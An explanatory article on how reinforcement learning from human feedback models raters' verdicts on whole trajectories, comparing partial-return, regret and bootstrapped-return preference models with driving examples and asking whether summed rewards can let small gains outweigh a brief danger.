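# How people judge whole trajectories, and what that does to safety signals learned from their judgements

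## How whole runs are judged and how machines learn from the verdicts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's verdicts on its behaviour. A learning program turns many of these verdicts into a numerical score, then adjusts the system so that its behaviour scores higher. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the method from simulated robots and Atari games to ChatGPT. OpenAI, which developed ChatGPT, credited RLHF in the launch announcement.

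A verdict usually covers more than one moment, whether it is about a two-second clip, a drive across town or a long written answer. The person judging has to form one opinion from many moments, and the learning program has to include some assumption about how they did so.

### The parts of a run

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent makes a series of decisions. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard setup, in which each action changes the state of the agent's surroundings and may be followed by a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

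Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds it learns a sensible pattern of switching, because that collects more reward.

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run, and a segment is a shorter stretch of it shown to a rater. A moment score is how good or bad a single step is by the rater's own standards. Nobody observes moment scores. The rater may never have assigned any numbers, and the reward learned from verdicts is at best an estimate of these scores.

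An engineer can write down the reward for a thermostat without using raters, but this is harder for driving. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane, which is fine at low speed to get round a pothole but not at high speed on a clear road. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but no fixed penalty per second fits both cases. A person who watches the drive can still say whether it was acceptable.

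### Three forms of verdict

The most common form of judgement is a comparison. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors could also call the clips equally good or decline to compare them, in which case the pair was excluded from the data. Each answer took three to five seconds, and about an hour of answers was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. With chat models, people usually compare two replies to the same prompt. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) complain in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that comparison is so dominant that people treat it as a synonym for RLHF, although it is only one narrow way to express an opinion. Researchers can also ask two questions about the same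 pair. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), evaluators pick the more helpful of two trajectories and, separately, the more harmless.

With ratings, a person judges one segment at a time, on a scale that might run from "very bad" to "very good". White, Wu and colleagues (2023), who developed this form of feedback in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a rater who only compares cannot say "A is better than B, but they're both bad". The best number of grades is less clear. In their simulations, a walking robot learned better with five or six grades than with fewer, while a four-legged one did well with two or three and got worse as the number rose.

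The third form is a plain label, safe or unsafe. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) have the rater mark a segment unsafe if the agent was in an unsafe state at any point in it. Low and colleagues treat a run as acceptable as long as some unspoken running total of bad behaviour stays below the rater's tolerance. A drive with one bad second fails under Chirra's rule but may well pass under Low's, so even a yes-or-no label depends on a rule for combining moments. Chirra and colleagues give raters that rule because, they argue, people left to their own judgement label less consistently. Raters who compare or grade runs seldom get one. Christiano's contractors, for example, had a one- or two-sentence description of the task.

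### From verdicts to a reward

To learn from comparisons, a program needs a preference model, a rule that gives the probability that a rater will prefer one segment to another. It has two parts. One combines the moment scores within each segment into a single segment score. The other turns a pair of segment scores into a probability, and here almost everyone uses the same formula, logistic choice. If S(A) and S(B) are the two segment scores, then

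P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A's score rises above the other, the probability climbs towards 1, steeply at first and then more slowly. This formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. It is closely related to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both scores leaves every prediction the same, as Lambert notes. This is the mathematical side of White's complaint that comparisons cannot show whether both options were bad.

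The formula allows for human error, since a rater may pick the worse of two similar segments almost half the time. But it arguably allows for too little error when one segment is much better than the other. People misclick and lose concentration even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

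The fitting itself goes as follows. A neural network takes in the state and action at one step and puts out a number, its current guess at the reward for that step. The program combines these numbers into segment scores, computes the probability of each verdict on record, and measures the misfit with the cross-entropy loss. For a single comparison the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater actually chose. (If the rater called a tie, each answer counts half.)

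| Segment score of A minus that of B | Predicted chance that the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A confident wrong prediction adds far more to the loss than an uncertain one. The program sums the loss over all the comparisons and adjusts the network's settings in small steps to lower the total. The trained network then supplies the missing reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy on it. In Christiano's set-up, the policy kept producing new behaviour while raters compared fresh clips of it and the program kept refitting the reward.

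For ratings and labels, only what the model predicts has to change. White and colleagues divide the range of segment scores into bands, one for each grade, and set the boundaries so that each band holds as many segments as the rater gave that grade. A segment's most probable grade is the one whose band contains its score, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the rater chose. For a safe/unsafe label, the model predicts the probability that the rater will answer "safe". In every version, the program needs some way to get from single steps to a prediction for the whole segment before it can compare that prediction with the verdict.

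### Three drives

Take three drives, each ten steps long, that start from the same place. The numbers are one rater's moment scores.

| | Steps 1–4 | Step 5 | Steps 6–9 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1 | +1 each | −4 | +1 each | +1 |
| Drive 2 | +1 each | +1 | +1 each | −4 |
| Drive 3 | 0 each | 0 | 0 each | 0 |

The −4 is a brush with a pedestrian, which comes halfway through Drive 1 and at the very end of Drive 2. Both drives are otherwise good and brisk. Drive 3 is slow, and nothing in it is either good or bad. Readers may want to decide which drive is best and which is worst, and why, before reading on. Drives 1 and 2 contain the same ten scores, so anyone who ranks one above the other is responding to when the brush happened.

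### Which step earned the verdict

Suppose a rater prefers Drive 3 to Drive 1. The learning program has this one answer and a record of speeds, positions and distances for twenty steps, but not the table of moment scores. The rater may have chosen Drive 3 because of the brush with the pedestrian in Drive 1, or may dislike fast driving and have found every step of Drive 1 slightly worse than it should have been. If the program adds step scores together, taking 2 points off step 5 lowers Drive 1's segment score by the same amount as taking 0.2 points off each of its ten steps. The predicted probability and the loss are then the same in both cases, so this one verdict doesn't favour either explanation.

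This is a form of the credit assignment problem, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues describe it as the problem of dividing credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. The classic problem is to find which decision caused the outcome, such as which move lost a game. When people judge the run, there is also the question of which moment swayed the rater, and that moment may not be the one that caused the outcome. For example, a driver looks away at step 3, which causes the brush at step 5, but the rater winces at step 5.

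More verdicts help. If the same rater also prefers another fast drive, with no pedestrian in it, to Drive 3, a dislike of speed no longer explains the first answer. With enough varied comparisons, the learner should assign the blame correctly. In practice this can work badly. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) argue that such methods need large amounts of data and produce poor rewards because credit assignment is unsolved. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined the learned rewards directly, using simulated robot-arm tasks for which the true reward was known. A standard learner gave nearly the same reward to every step of a segment. In a peg-unplugging task, more than 40% of steps had a true reward below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the learned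 rewards bunched around 0.4 to 0.5.

Gao and colleagues attribute the flatness to the loss, which they say stops pushing two segments apart once the preferred one is ahead. In fact the push only weakens, from 0.5 at a tie to 0.12 when the preferred segment leads by 2 and 0.02 when it leads by 4. But when the program adds up step scores, the loss pushes equally on the score of every step in the segment, whichever step the rater had in mind, and this alone partly explains a flat result. Gao and colleagues' own method gives more weight to steps that resemble an expert's demonstration, and its rewards were much closer to the true ones. On the peg task, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of rewards (a measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect match) was 0.48, against 4.46 for the standard learner. The demonstration is extra information, though, and the experiments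 used only 100 or 200 comparisons, so part of the standard learner's trouble may be a shortage of data.

The obvious remedy is to ask about shorter stretches. Chirra and colleagues observe that this makes it easier to assign blame but takes more of the rater's time, and that the ambiguity disappears only when each segment is a single step. Shorter segments are not always better, though, because Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare short clips nearly as fast as single frozen states, and that the answers about clips were much more useful. Checking a run at intermediate points narrows down where a violation occurred, but may not identify the exact step. In an example from Low and colleagues, a reviewer passes the first 20 steps of a run and fails the first 40, so the labels can only place the violation somewhere between steps 21 and 40.

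Runs are also getting longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the problem of assigning credit to individual actions when language models work as agents, browsing the web or repairing software over ten to more than a hundred turns. Training often supplies a single success-or-failure signal at the end. If the run fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

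### Three accounts of the rater

Even with more verdicts, the program still needs a combining rule. If a rater preferred Drive 3 to Drive 1, the amount of blame step 5 of Drive 1 deserves depends on how the rater weighed that step against the nine good ones. The program has to assume how the rater did this before it can learn anything.

Researchers usually assume that raters judge a segment only by its partial return, the sum of its moment scores. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found that nearly all the recent work they reviewed makes this assumption. They propose that raters instead judge by regret, or how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available. A third account, the peak-end rule, comes from psychological studies by Daniel Kahneman and others of how people look back on painful or pleasant episodes.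 Under this rule, people's verdicts depend largely on the most intense moment and the last one, and hardly at all on the rest.

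## The view that raters add up the moments

On the partial-return account, the rater adds up the moment scores, and the sum serves as the segment score in the logistic formula. If r is the moment score of a single step, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σr over A − Σr over B))).

Christiano and colleagues put the model in this form in 2017, but the practice of summing over steps is older. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, trace it to work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. They note that it assumes the rater judges each step independently of the others, adds accurately and gives every step the same weight. Christiano and colleagues didn't defend these assumptions. In a footnote, they concede that the formula could be read as treating people as indifferent to when things happen within a clip,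 and that discounting would also have been reasonable.

The scores add up to 5 for Drive 1, 5 for Drive 2 and 0 for Drive 3. The model therefore predicts that a rater is equally likely to prefer Drive 1 or Drive 2, and has a 99.3% chance of preferring either of them to Drive 3. Christiano's allowance for random answers lowers that chance to 94%. Readers who ranked Drive 3 first, or Drive 2 below Drive 1, either did not judge by adding or would have given the brush with the pedestrian a score other than −4.

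Nine years later, the sum is still the default. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) write in *SP3O* that most of the literature has assumed it, although their own model also counts the rater's estimate of what will follow the segment. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), on self-driving cars, has annotators pick the drive with the more ethically appropriate actions and uses this sum to fit a reward model to their choices. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who train language models to reason usually read preferences as rewards or partial sums of rewards, and criticizes the practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also disagrees with the default, and has simulated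 raters compare whole trajectories because sums over short segments give labels that don't match human judgements.

### Why adding is attractive

Partial return is easy to compute because it doesn't require estimating what the agent should have done instead, or what would have happened next. A regret model needs both estimates, and Knox and colleagues found theirs slower to compute for that reason. The sum also has the same form as the goal of reinforcement learning, so a reward fitted this way can be used directly in any standard training algorithm. Bewley and Lecue, who use the sum themselves, say that its advantage is simplicity and mathematical convenience rather than "any well-evidenced psychological validity".

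Assuming that raters add up the moments has also worked in practice. With 700 human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. They also ran the tasks with a simulated rater that always picked the clip with the higher true sum. Real people's answers were usually between half as efficient and just as efficient as the simulated rater's. The loss would probably have been larger if people's verdicts were nothing like sums. But the clips lasted only a second or two, which leaves little room for one moment to stand out from the rest.

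### The argument that adding is correct

There is a more principled defence, and it comes from research on pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, ask how one ought to evaluate an episode, given a record of how good or bad each instant felt to the person living through it. Their "instant utility" plays the part of the moment score here. They propose four axioms:

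| Axiom | What it demands | Applied to a drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Neutral stretches | Adding a stretch that is neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged | A wait at a red light, if truly neutral, neither helps nor hurts |
| 2. Better moments | Raising the score of a moment never lowers the total | A smoother turn can't make the drive worse |
| 3. Better parts | Replacing one part with a better part improves the whole, whatever comes before or after | If one way of parking beats another, it does so after a good drive and after a bad one |
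| 4. Equal gains | Raising two episodes by the same amount for the same length of time leaves their order unchanged | An extra point per second for ten seconds counts the same in either drive |

Kahneman and colleagues prove that Axioms 1 to 3, together with a continuity condition, hold exactly when one ranks episodes by summing scores over time (strictly, integrating them, because time is continuous). The scores may be rescaled first, as long as zero stays at zero and no better moment ends up with a lower score than a worse one. If Axiom 4 replaces Axiom 3, the ranking follows the sum of the original scores.

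It follows that order doesn't matter, only how much time the episode spends at each level, so Drives 1 and 2 must tie. The first two axioms are enough to show that an extra bad stretch can't improve an episode. Adding a neutral stretch to the end leaves the total the same, by Axiom 1. Lowering every moment of that stretch below zero then can't raise the total, by Axiom 2, and under the plain sum it must lower it. This rule is hard to argue with, but Kahneman and colleagues report that people violate it when they look back on pain. They regard this as a mistake people make, not a problem with the rule.

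The case for adding up the moments depends mostly on Axiom 3, which is also the easiest axiom to doubt. Kahneman and colleagues give a counterexample themselves: whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They answer that the axiom applies to how each moment feels, not to the activity. The walk feels worse after tennis, so its moments already have lower scores, and the combining rule doesn't need to adjust for the morning.

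The same answer works for driving, but the score for each moment has to reflect the situation, because hard braking is good when a child has run into the road and bad when the road is empty. A learning program can score moments this way only if its description of each step includes the relevant history. In the Atari games, for example, Christiano's network saw the last four frames. *Back to Kahneman* makes a similar argument about the original theory. It argues that the measurements must capture everything relevant about each instant, that the episode must be independent of others it might be combined with, and that such episodes may be hard to find. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, also finds philosophical problems with separating an episode into parts and with ignoring the order of events.

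Even if the axioms are right, they only show how a person ought to judge a run. If raters don't add up the moments, a program that assumes they do will infer the wrong scores.

### What the verdicts of a perfect adder leave out

Knox and colleagues show that even if raters do add up the moments, their verdicts may not be enough to recover a suitable reward. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited verdicts on every pair of segments of a given length would let a learner recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is always identifiable, and that the partial return model can fail to be when raters make no errors, when runs vary in length, or when segments are a single step long.

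When raters add up the moments without error, their comparisons of single outcomes may show that a loss is worse than a safe outcome without showing how much worse. For example, an agent can play safe and score 0, or take a gamble with even odds of a win and a loss of 10. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe. In both cases the rater prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so the learner can't tell which policy is best. The same problem arises if the win is fixed at 10 and the loss could be either 9 or 11.

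The problem can arise even when chance plays no part. Suppose an agent can quit at once for −10 or finish a job in two steps, and the rater sees only one step at a time. Finishing is better than quitting if each step scores −4, for a total of −8, but worse if each scores −6, for a total of −12. In both cases, the rater prefers each step of the job to quitting. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a case for any fixed segment length, by making the longer route one step too long to fit into a segment.

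The usual reply is that real raters make errors, and that these errors are informative. Raters make more errors when two segments are close in value, so the error rate shows how large the gap is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that with unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind, between segments of any length, a learner can recover the reward of every step that could occur. Without noise, the learner gets little more than an ordering of the segments.

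Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. A logistic rater would pick the safe outcome over a win of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a win of 11 about once in 60,000. Nobody collects enough answers to the same question to see the difference. If all the scores were ten times smaller, the error rates would be 29% and 25%, which several hundred answers could tell apart. Error rates therefore give a lot of information about small gaps and almost none about large ones. Misclicks make large gaps even harder to measure, because with Christiano's allowance for random answers, raters pick the worse option about 5% of the time whether the gap is 9 or 11. The gaps are presumably largest for severe dangers, so the reply is weakest there.

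Knox and colleagues also tested the reply by simulation, on small grids where some squares gave either a large or a small score with equal probability. Each learner had 3,000 comparisons.

| Win / loss on a risky square | Partial return, no errors | Partial return, logistic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | 10 of 10 grids solved | 10 of 10 |
| 100 / −1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 / −50 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
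| 100 / −1,000 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Adding noise fixed one of the two failing cases. It isn't obvious why it helped even there, since a logistic rater would almost never err over gaps this wide. The regret model solved every grid when it learned from verdicts generated by regret.

Adding the same constant to the score of every step changes the totals of two equal-length segments by the same amount. No verdict changes, because only the gap between the totals matters, as *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) also notes. But the best policy can change a great deal when runs differ in length. Suppose a trip takes ten steps, each worth +1, and a crash scores −4 and ends the trip. Finishing scores 10 and crashing at the first step scores −4. Subtracting 2 from every step, while leaving the time after the end at 0, changes these scores to −10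 and −6, so the agent does best to crash immediately. Both sets of scores fit comparisons of equal-length segments equally well.

Knox and colleagues encountered this problem with real people's answers. When they left out segments in which the run ended early, the partial-return learner scored −12.7 on a scale where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is the score of an agent acting at random.

The simplest remedy is to make every run equally long, because a constant added to the reward at each step then adds the same total to every policy. Christiano and colleagues did this for a different reason. An ending such as a fall gives the agent information about the task, and they wanted it to learn only from human feedback. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. They also shifted the learned rewards to average zero, since the comparisons didn't determine the rewards'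 absolute level. Knox and colleagues complain that papers using such fixes don't discuss the underlying assumptions about what the rater wants.

Their own remedy is to score all time after a run ends as zero, and to include segments that end early. That gives the scale a fixed point, much as Axiom 1 does with its neutral stretches. They call the remedy imperfect because a rater may not value the time afterwards at zero. For example, ending early has some value if finishing one delivery frees the robot to start another.

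**Segments of a single step.** Agents often discount, which means they give less weight to a reward the later it comes. Suppose one action earns 1 now and another earns 2 on the next step. An agent that multiplies next-step rewards by 0.9 should wait, since 1.8 is more than 1, but an agent that multiplies them by 0.4 should take the 1 now, since 0.8 is less. A one-step segment has no later rewards, so the discount doesn't change verdicts on such segments.

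This case arises in practice. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language models learned from segments of length one, and the standard reward model that Lambert describes gives one score to a whole reply. Skalse and colleagues assume that the learner knows the discount, but if one reply is the whole task, there is nothing later to discount. The problem returns when a conversation or a job runs over many turns. Scoring a reply as a single step also leaves open how people combine moments. However the rater weighed the good and bad sentences, the learner gets only one number, with no separate score for the bad sentence.

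### Whether small gains can drown a brief danger

The other worry about adding is that the longer a drive is, the less a brush with a pedestrian matters to the total. Drive 1 includes such a brush and still scores 5, because nine pleasant steps outweigh it. If the same drive were stretched to a hundred steps, it would score 95.

Kahneman and colleagues state that, in an episode with one good period and one bad one, the shorter period decides the overall verdict only if it is more intense than the other by a larger factor than it is shorter. In Drive 1, the good steps outnumber the bad one nine to one, so the brush would have to be more than nine times as bad as an ordinary step is good for the drive to be judged bad overall. Kahneman and colleagues consider this a virtue of the rule, since people who ignore duration may approve of a short thrill followed by a long spell of mild misery.

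Defenders of the sum can say that −4 was the wrong score. If it is changed to −10, Drive 1 totals −1 and ranks below Drive 3. The formula sets no limit on how low a moment's score can go, and the rescaling that Axioms 1 to 3 permit can make the worst moments' scores as low as one likes.

Still, any finite score for danger fails on a long enough drive, and −10 is already too small for one of twelve steps. Someone who holds that no amount of brisk driving makes up for endangering a pedestrian can't express that view as a sum. They could accept Axioms 1 to 3 as worded, rank drives by danger first and use everything else to break ties, but they would have to reject the continuity condition. But every trip carries some risk, so an agent that put avoiding danger before everything else would do best never to leave the kerb. To that extent a finite penalty for danger seems right, and the dispute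 is then about how large it should be.

Whether a learner will learn a large enough penalty is less certain, because several common choices limit extreme scores. Assmus and colleagues assume in their theory that every step's reward lies between 0 and 1. On that scale, nine steps at 0.7 and one at 0 add up to 6.3, more than the 6 from ten steps at 0.6. Knox and colleagues mention that some researchers deal with the arbitrary constant by passing rewards through the tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1. If neutral steps score 0 and good steps no less, Drive 3 can then lead Drive 1 by at most 1 point. The model can therefore give at most a 73% probability that a rater will prefer Drive 3, even if the rater picks that uneventful drive every time.

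Bewley and Lecue's method dilutes the penalty for a dangerous step more directly. It first estimates a score for each whole run, then divides that score evenly over the steps, because there is no way to tell in advance which ones were responsible. If a run of 200 steps has a total of −100 because of one crash, and no other run visits the same situation, the crash gets −0.5, the same as every other step. The method can separate the crash from the other steps only with more runs, some with crashes and some without. Bewley and Lecue first tried a standard regression, which gave extreme scores to situations that only very bad or very good runs had visited, even for a single step. They dropped it partly because they found those results brittle.

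## The view that raters judge how far behaviour fell short of the best choice

Knox and colleagues propose a regret model, which measures how much expected total score the agent lost in a segment by not taking the best available actions. A segment has zero regret if every choice was the best available, however bad the circumstances, and each mistake adds regret.

### How to calculate regret

The state value V(s) is the expected total score from situation s onward if the agent makes the best choices. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a in situation s and makes the best choices after that. The regret of a step is V(s) − Q(s, a), which is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. The regret of a segment is the sum of the regrets of its steps.

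When chance plays no part, an action has only one possible result. It earns the moment score r and leads to the next state s′, so Q(s, a) = r + V(s′), and the regret of the step is V(s) − r − V(s′). For a segment of three steps, running from state s0 to state s3, the sum is

[V(s0) − r0 − V(s1)] + [V(s1) − r1 − V(s2)] + [V(s2) − r2 − V(s3)].

V(s1) and V(s2) each appear once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel. The same happens to the intermediate values in a segment of any length, which leaves

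regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)).

This is the most the agent could have got from the start, minus what it did get and the most it can still get.

Suppose the best possible drive scores +1 at all ten steps. In Drive 1, the driver looks away at step 3, and from then on nothing can prevent the brush with the pedestrian at step 5.

| Step | State value before | Moment score | State value after | Regret |
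|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | +1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 (looks away) | 8 | +1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (the brush) | 1 | −4 | 5 | 0 |
| 6–10 | 5, falling to 1 | +1 each | 4, falling to 0 | 0 each |

The regrets add up to 5, which equals the starting value of 10 minus the partial return of 5. All of the regret falls on step 3. The brush has none, because by then the driver had no better option. A rater who judges by regret would therefore find no fault with a clip of steps 4 to 6, although its partial return is −2. A learning algorithm based on regret can infer from complaints about step 3 that step 5 has a low score. One based on partial return would instead score looking away as bad in itself and the brush as harmless.

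To predict verdicts, Knox and colleagues use the usual logistic formula, with minus the regret as the segment score.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret is still defined using V(s) − Q(s, a), which removes the effect of luck. The best choice therefore has zero regret even if it turns out badly. Real raters may well mark that choice down, or give credit for a risky action that happens to end well.

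### The car and the brick wall

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between the models with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, but the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with only a scrape. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers will prefer the second clip.

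Suppose a scrape scores −2, a crash scores −50 and everything else scores 0. Suppose also that when the first clip ends, the driver can no longer avoid the crash.

| Clip | State value at start | Partial return | State value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the partial-return model predicts an 88% chance that a rater will prefer the car that is about to crash, while the regret model predicts that the rater will almost certainly prefer the other car.

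The example depends on where the clips start and stop. If the first clip ran one second longer, it would include the crash, and both models would score the second clip higher. Even if the driver in the second clip had caused the emergency by speeding before the clip began, the clip's regret would still be zero. The regret model therefore does not penalise a dangerous moment when the mistake that led to it falls outside the clip.

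The models also disagree when every step has the same score, as in a delivery where each step scores −1 until the van arrives. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, but only the steps away have any regret. Knox and colleagues mention chess, go and soccer as similar cases, since the score stays constant until near the end.

### Why these verdicts reveal the best policies

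The regret model is identifiable because regret is never negative and is zero only when every action in the segment was a best action. With unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments, a learner can find the segments that no other segment beats, and these are exactly the ones made up of best actions. Any reward that reproduces all the verdicts must put the same segments at the top, so its best actions, and therefore its best policies, are the same as the rater's.

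The proof requires only that raters prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time, and that they choose evenly between segments with equal regret. It doesn't use the logistic formula or need raters to make errors, so the regret model, unlike the partial return model, doesn't depend on error rates.

If the win in the earlier gamble is worth 11, against an equally likely loss of 10, gambling is the best choice, so a rater who judges by regret prefers it to playing safe even when it ends in a loss. If the win is worth 9, the same rater prefers playing safe even when the gamble wins. The learner can therefore identify the best policy from a single comparison. Adding a constant to every step's score can now change the rater's preferences too, because if it makes crashing early the best choice, it also changes which segments have the least regret.

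The theorem guarantees that the learned reward identifies the best policies in the environment where the rater gave the verdicts. Its scores may still be wrong, so a reward learned on one road network could lead to the wrong actions on another.

With limited data, the advantage of regret is more modest. Knox and colleagues ran simulations on 100 randomly generated grids, giving each learner verdicts from raters who judged the way that learner assumed. After 30 comparisons of three-step segments, the regret learner came close to the best possible performance on 83 grids and the partial-return learner on 73. After 3,000 comparisons, they did so on 96 and 91. With 20-step segments and raters who made no errors, the two learners did about equally well.

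The regret model is slower to compute partly because every change to the learner's guess at the rewards can change which policy is best. For their main delivery task, Knox and colleagues prepared a library of policies that were best under 70 different rewards. They recorded how much of each component of the reward, such as coins or rough road, each policy would encounter on average. For any new guess, the program could then quickly estimate state values from the policies in the library that did best under that guess. This shortcut requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known components, and it works well only if the library contains a policy close to the best one.

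### Comparing complete runs

Much of the disagreement between partial return and regret disappears when raters compare complete runs. Suppose two runs start in the same state, both continue until the task ends, and chance plays no part. V(start) is the same for both runs, and V(end) is 0 because no reward remains. The runs then differ in regret by as much as they differ in partial return, so the two models give the same ranking and the same probabilities.

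The regrets for the three drives depend on whether the driver could have avoided the danger at full speed. If so, the best possible drive scores 10. If not, suppose no drive can score more than 5.

| | Partial return | Regret if the danger was avoidable | Regret if it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Drive 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Drive 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In both cases, Drives 1 and 2 tie, and each beats Drive 3 by 5 points. Anyone who ranked Drive 3 first, or Drive 2 below Drive 1, disagrees with the regret model as much as with the partial-return model.

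The worry that small gains can outweigh a brief danger also applies to regret. Good steps earn no credit that could offset the danger, but the slow drive loses a point at every step. If the drives lasted a hundred steps and the danger was avoidable, Drive 1 would still have a regret of 5, while Drive 3, the slow drive, would have a regret of 100.

The two models make the same predictions here only when raters compare drives. If raters grade Drive 1 on its own, one who judges by regret would call it flawless if the danger was unavoidable and mark it down otherwise, while one who adds up the moments would give it the same grade in both cases.

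This agreement is partly why *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses comparisons of whole trajectories. The researchers would have preferred their simulated raters to judge by regret, but computing regret takes a huge amount of computation in tasks such as setting pandemic lockdown rules or giving insulin to a diabetic patient. The raters ranked complete runs by total score instead. The drawback is that each judgement covers between 100 and 5,760 steps, depending on the task, and the researchers suspect that their results were noisy because it is hard to tell which steps were to blame.

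Using complete runs removes the need to choose between partial return and regret, but it doesn't show that either is correct. If people judge a whole run mainly by its worst moment and its ending, both models are wrong.

### Change in expected return and bootstrapped return

Other models also take account of the future without using regret itself.

| Model | Segment score |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Sum of moment scores |
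| Change in expected return | Sum of moment scores + V(end) − V(start) |
| Bootstrapped return | Sum of moment scores + the rater's own estimate of what will follow |
| Regret | Minus the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps |

Change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed when chance plays no part, but otherwise it also includes luck. In the gamble with a win of 11 and a loss of 10, the state value at the start is 0.5. Taking the gamble has zero regret whatever happens, but the change in expected return is +10.5 after a win and −10.5 after a loss. For runs with the same start and end, change in expected return gives the same ranking as partial return even when chance plays a part, which is useful for simulated patients and epidemics.

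Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose bootstrapped return in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. It also differs from regret in that it leaves out the value of the starting state and uses the rater's own expectations about the future, which may be mistaken.

Leaving out the start matters when one agent begins in a better position than the other. Suppose a delivery gives a reward of 50 and each step subtracts 1. One van starts two steps from the destination, drives one step away and comes back. It has lost 2 and can still gain 48, for a bootstrapped return of 46. Another van starts twenty steps away and takes two steps in the right direction. It has also lost 2 but can gain only 32 more, for a total of 30. A rater who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the first van, even though it wasted two steps, while one who judges by regret prefers the second, which made no mistakes. Real people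 may fall in between, since in Knox and colleagues' human data the start counted for about half as much as regret requires.

### Raters with mistaken beliefs

The main objection to the regret model is that raters often don't know what the best action was. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise faultless behaviour, and that this assumption is less accurate when raters have less expertise. Marklund and Van Roy argue that the assumption is often untenable, and note that one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions people can't make well.

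In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows the robot moving left, towards a dead end, and a longer clip shows it getting closer to the treasure. A rater prefers the first clip because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. A learner that assumes that preferences reflect regret, and uses the real layout, also assumes that the rater knows that layout. It can then explain the preference only by inferring that the rater wants the robot on the left, so it assigns a large reward there.

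The same mistake could hide a danger. Suppose a rater overestimates how quickly cars can stop, and so approves of driving close behind the car in front. A learner with the correct braking distances might infer that the rater doesn't much mind collisions.

With bootstrapped return, the learner fits one function for the reward at each step and another for the rater's estimate of the reward still to come when the clip ends. In the treasure example, the estimate is high at the left edge, while the reward stays at the treasure. The learner can then train a policy on the reward alone.

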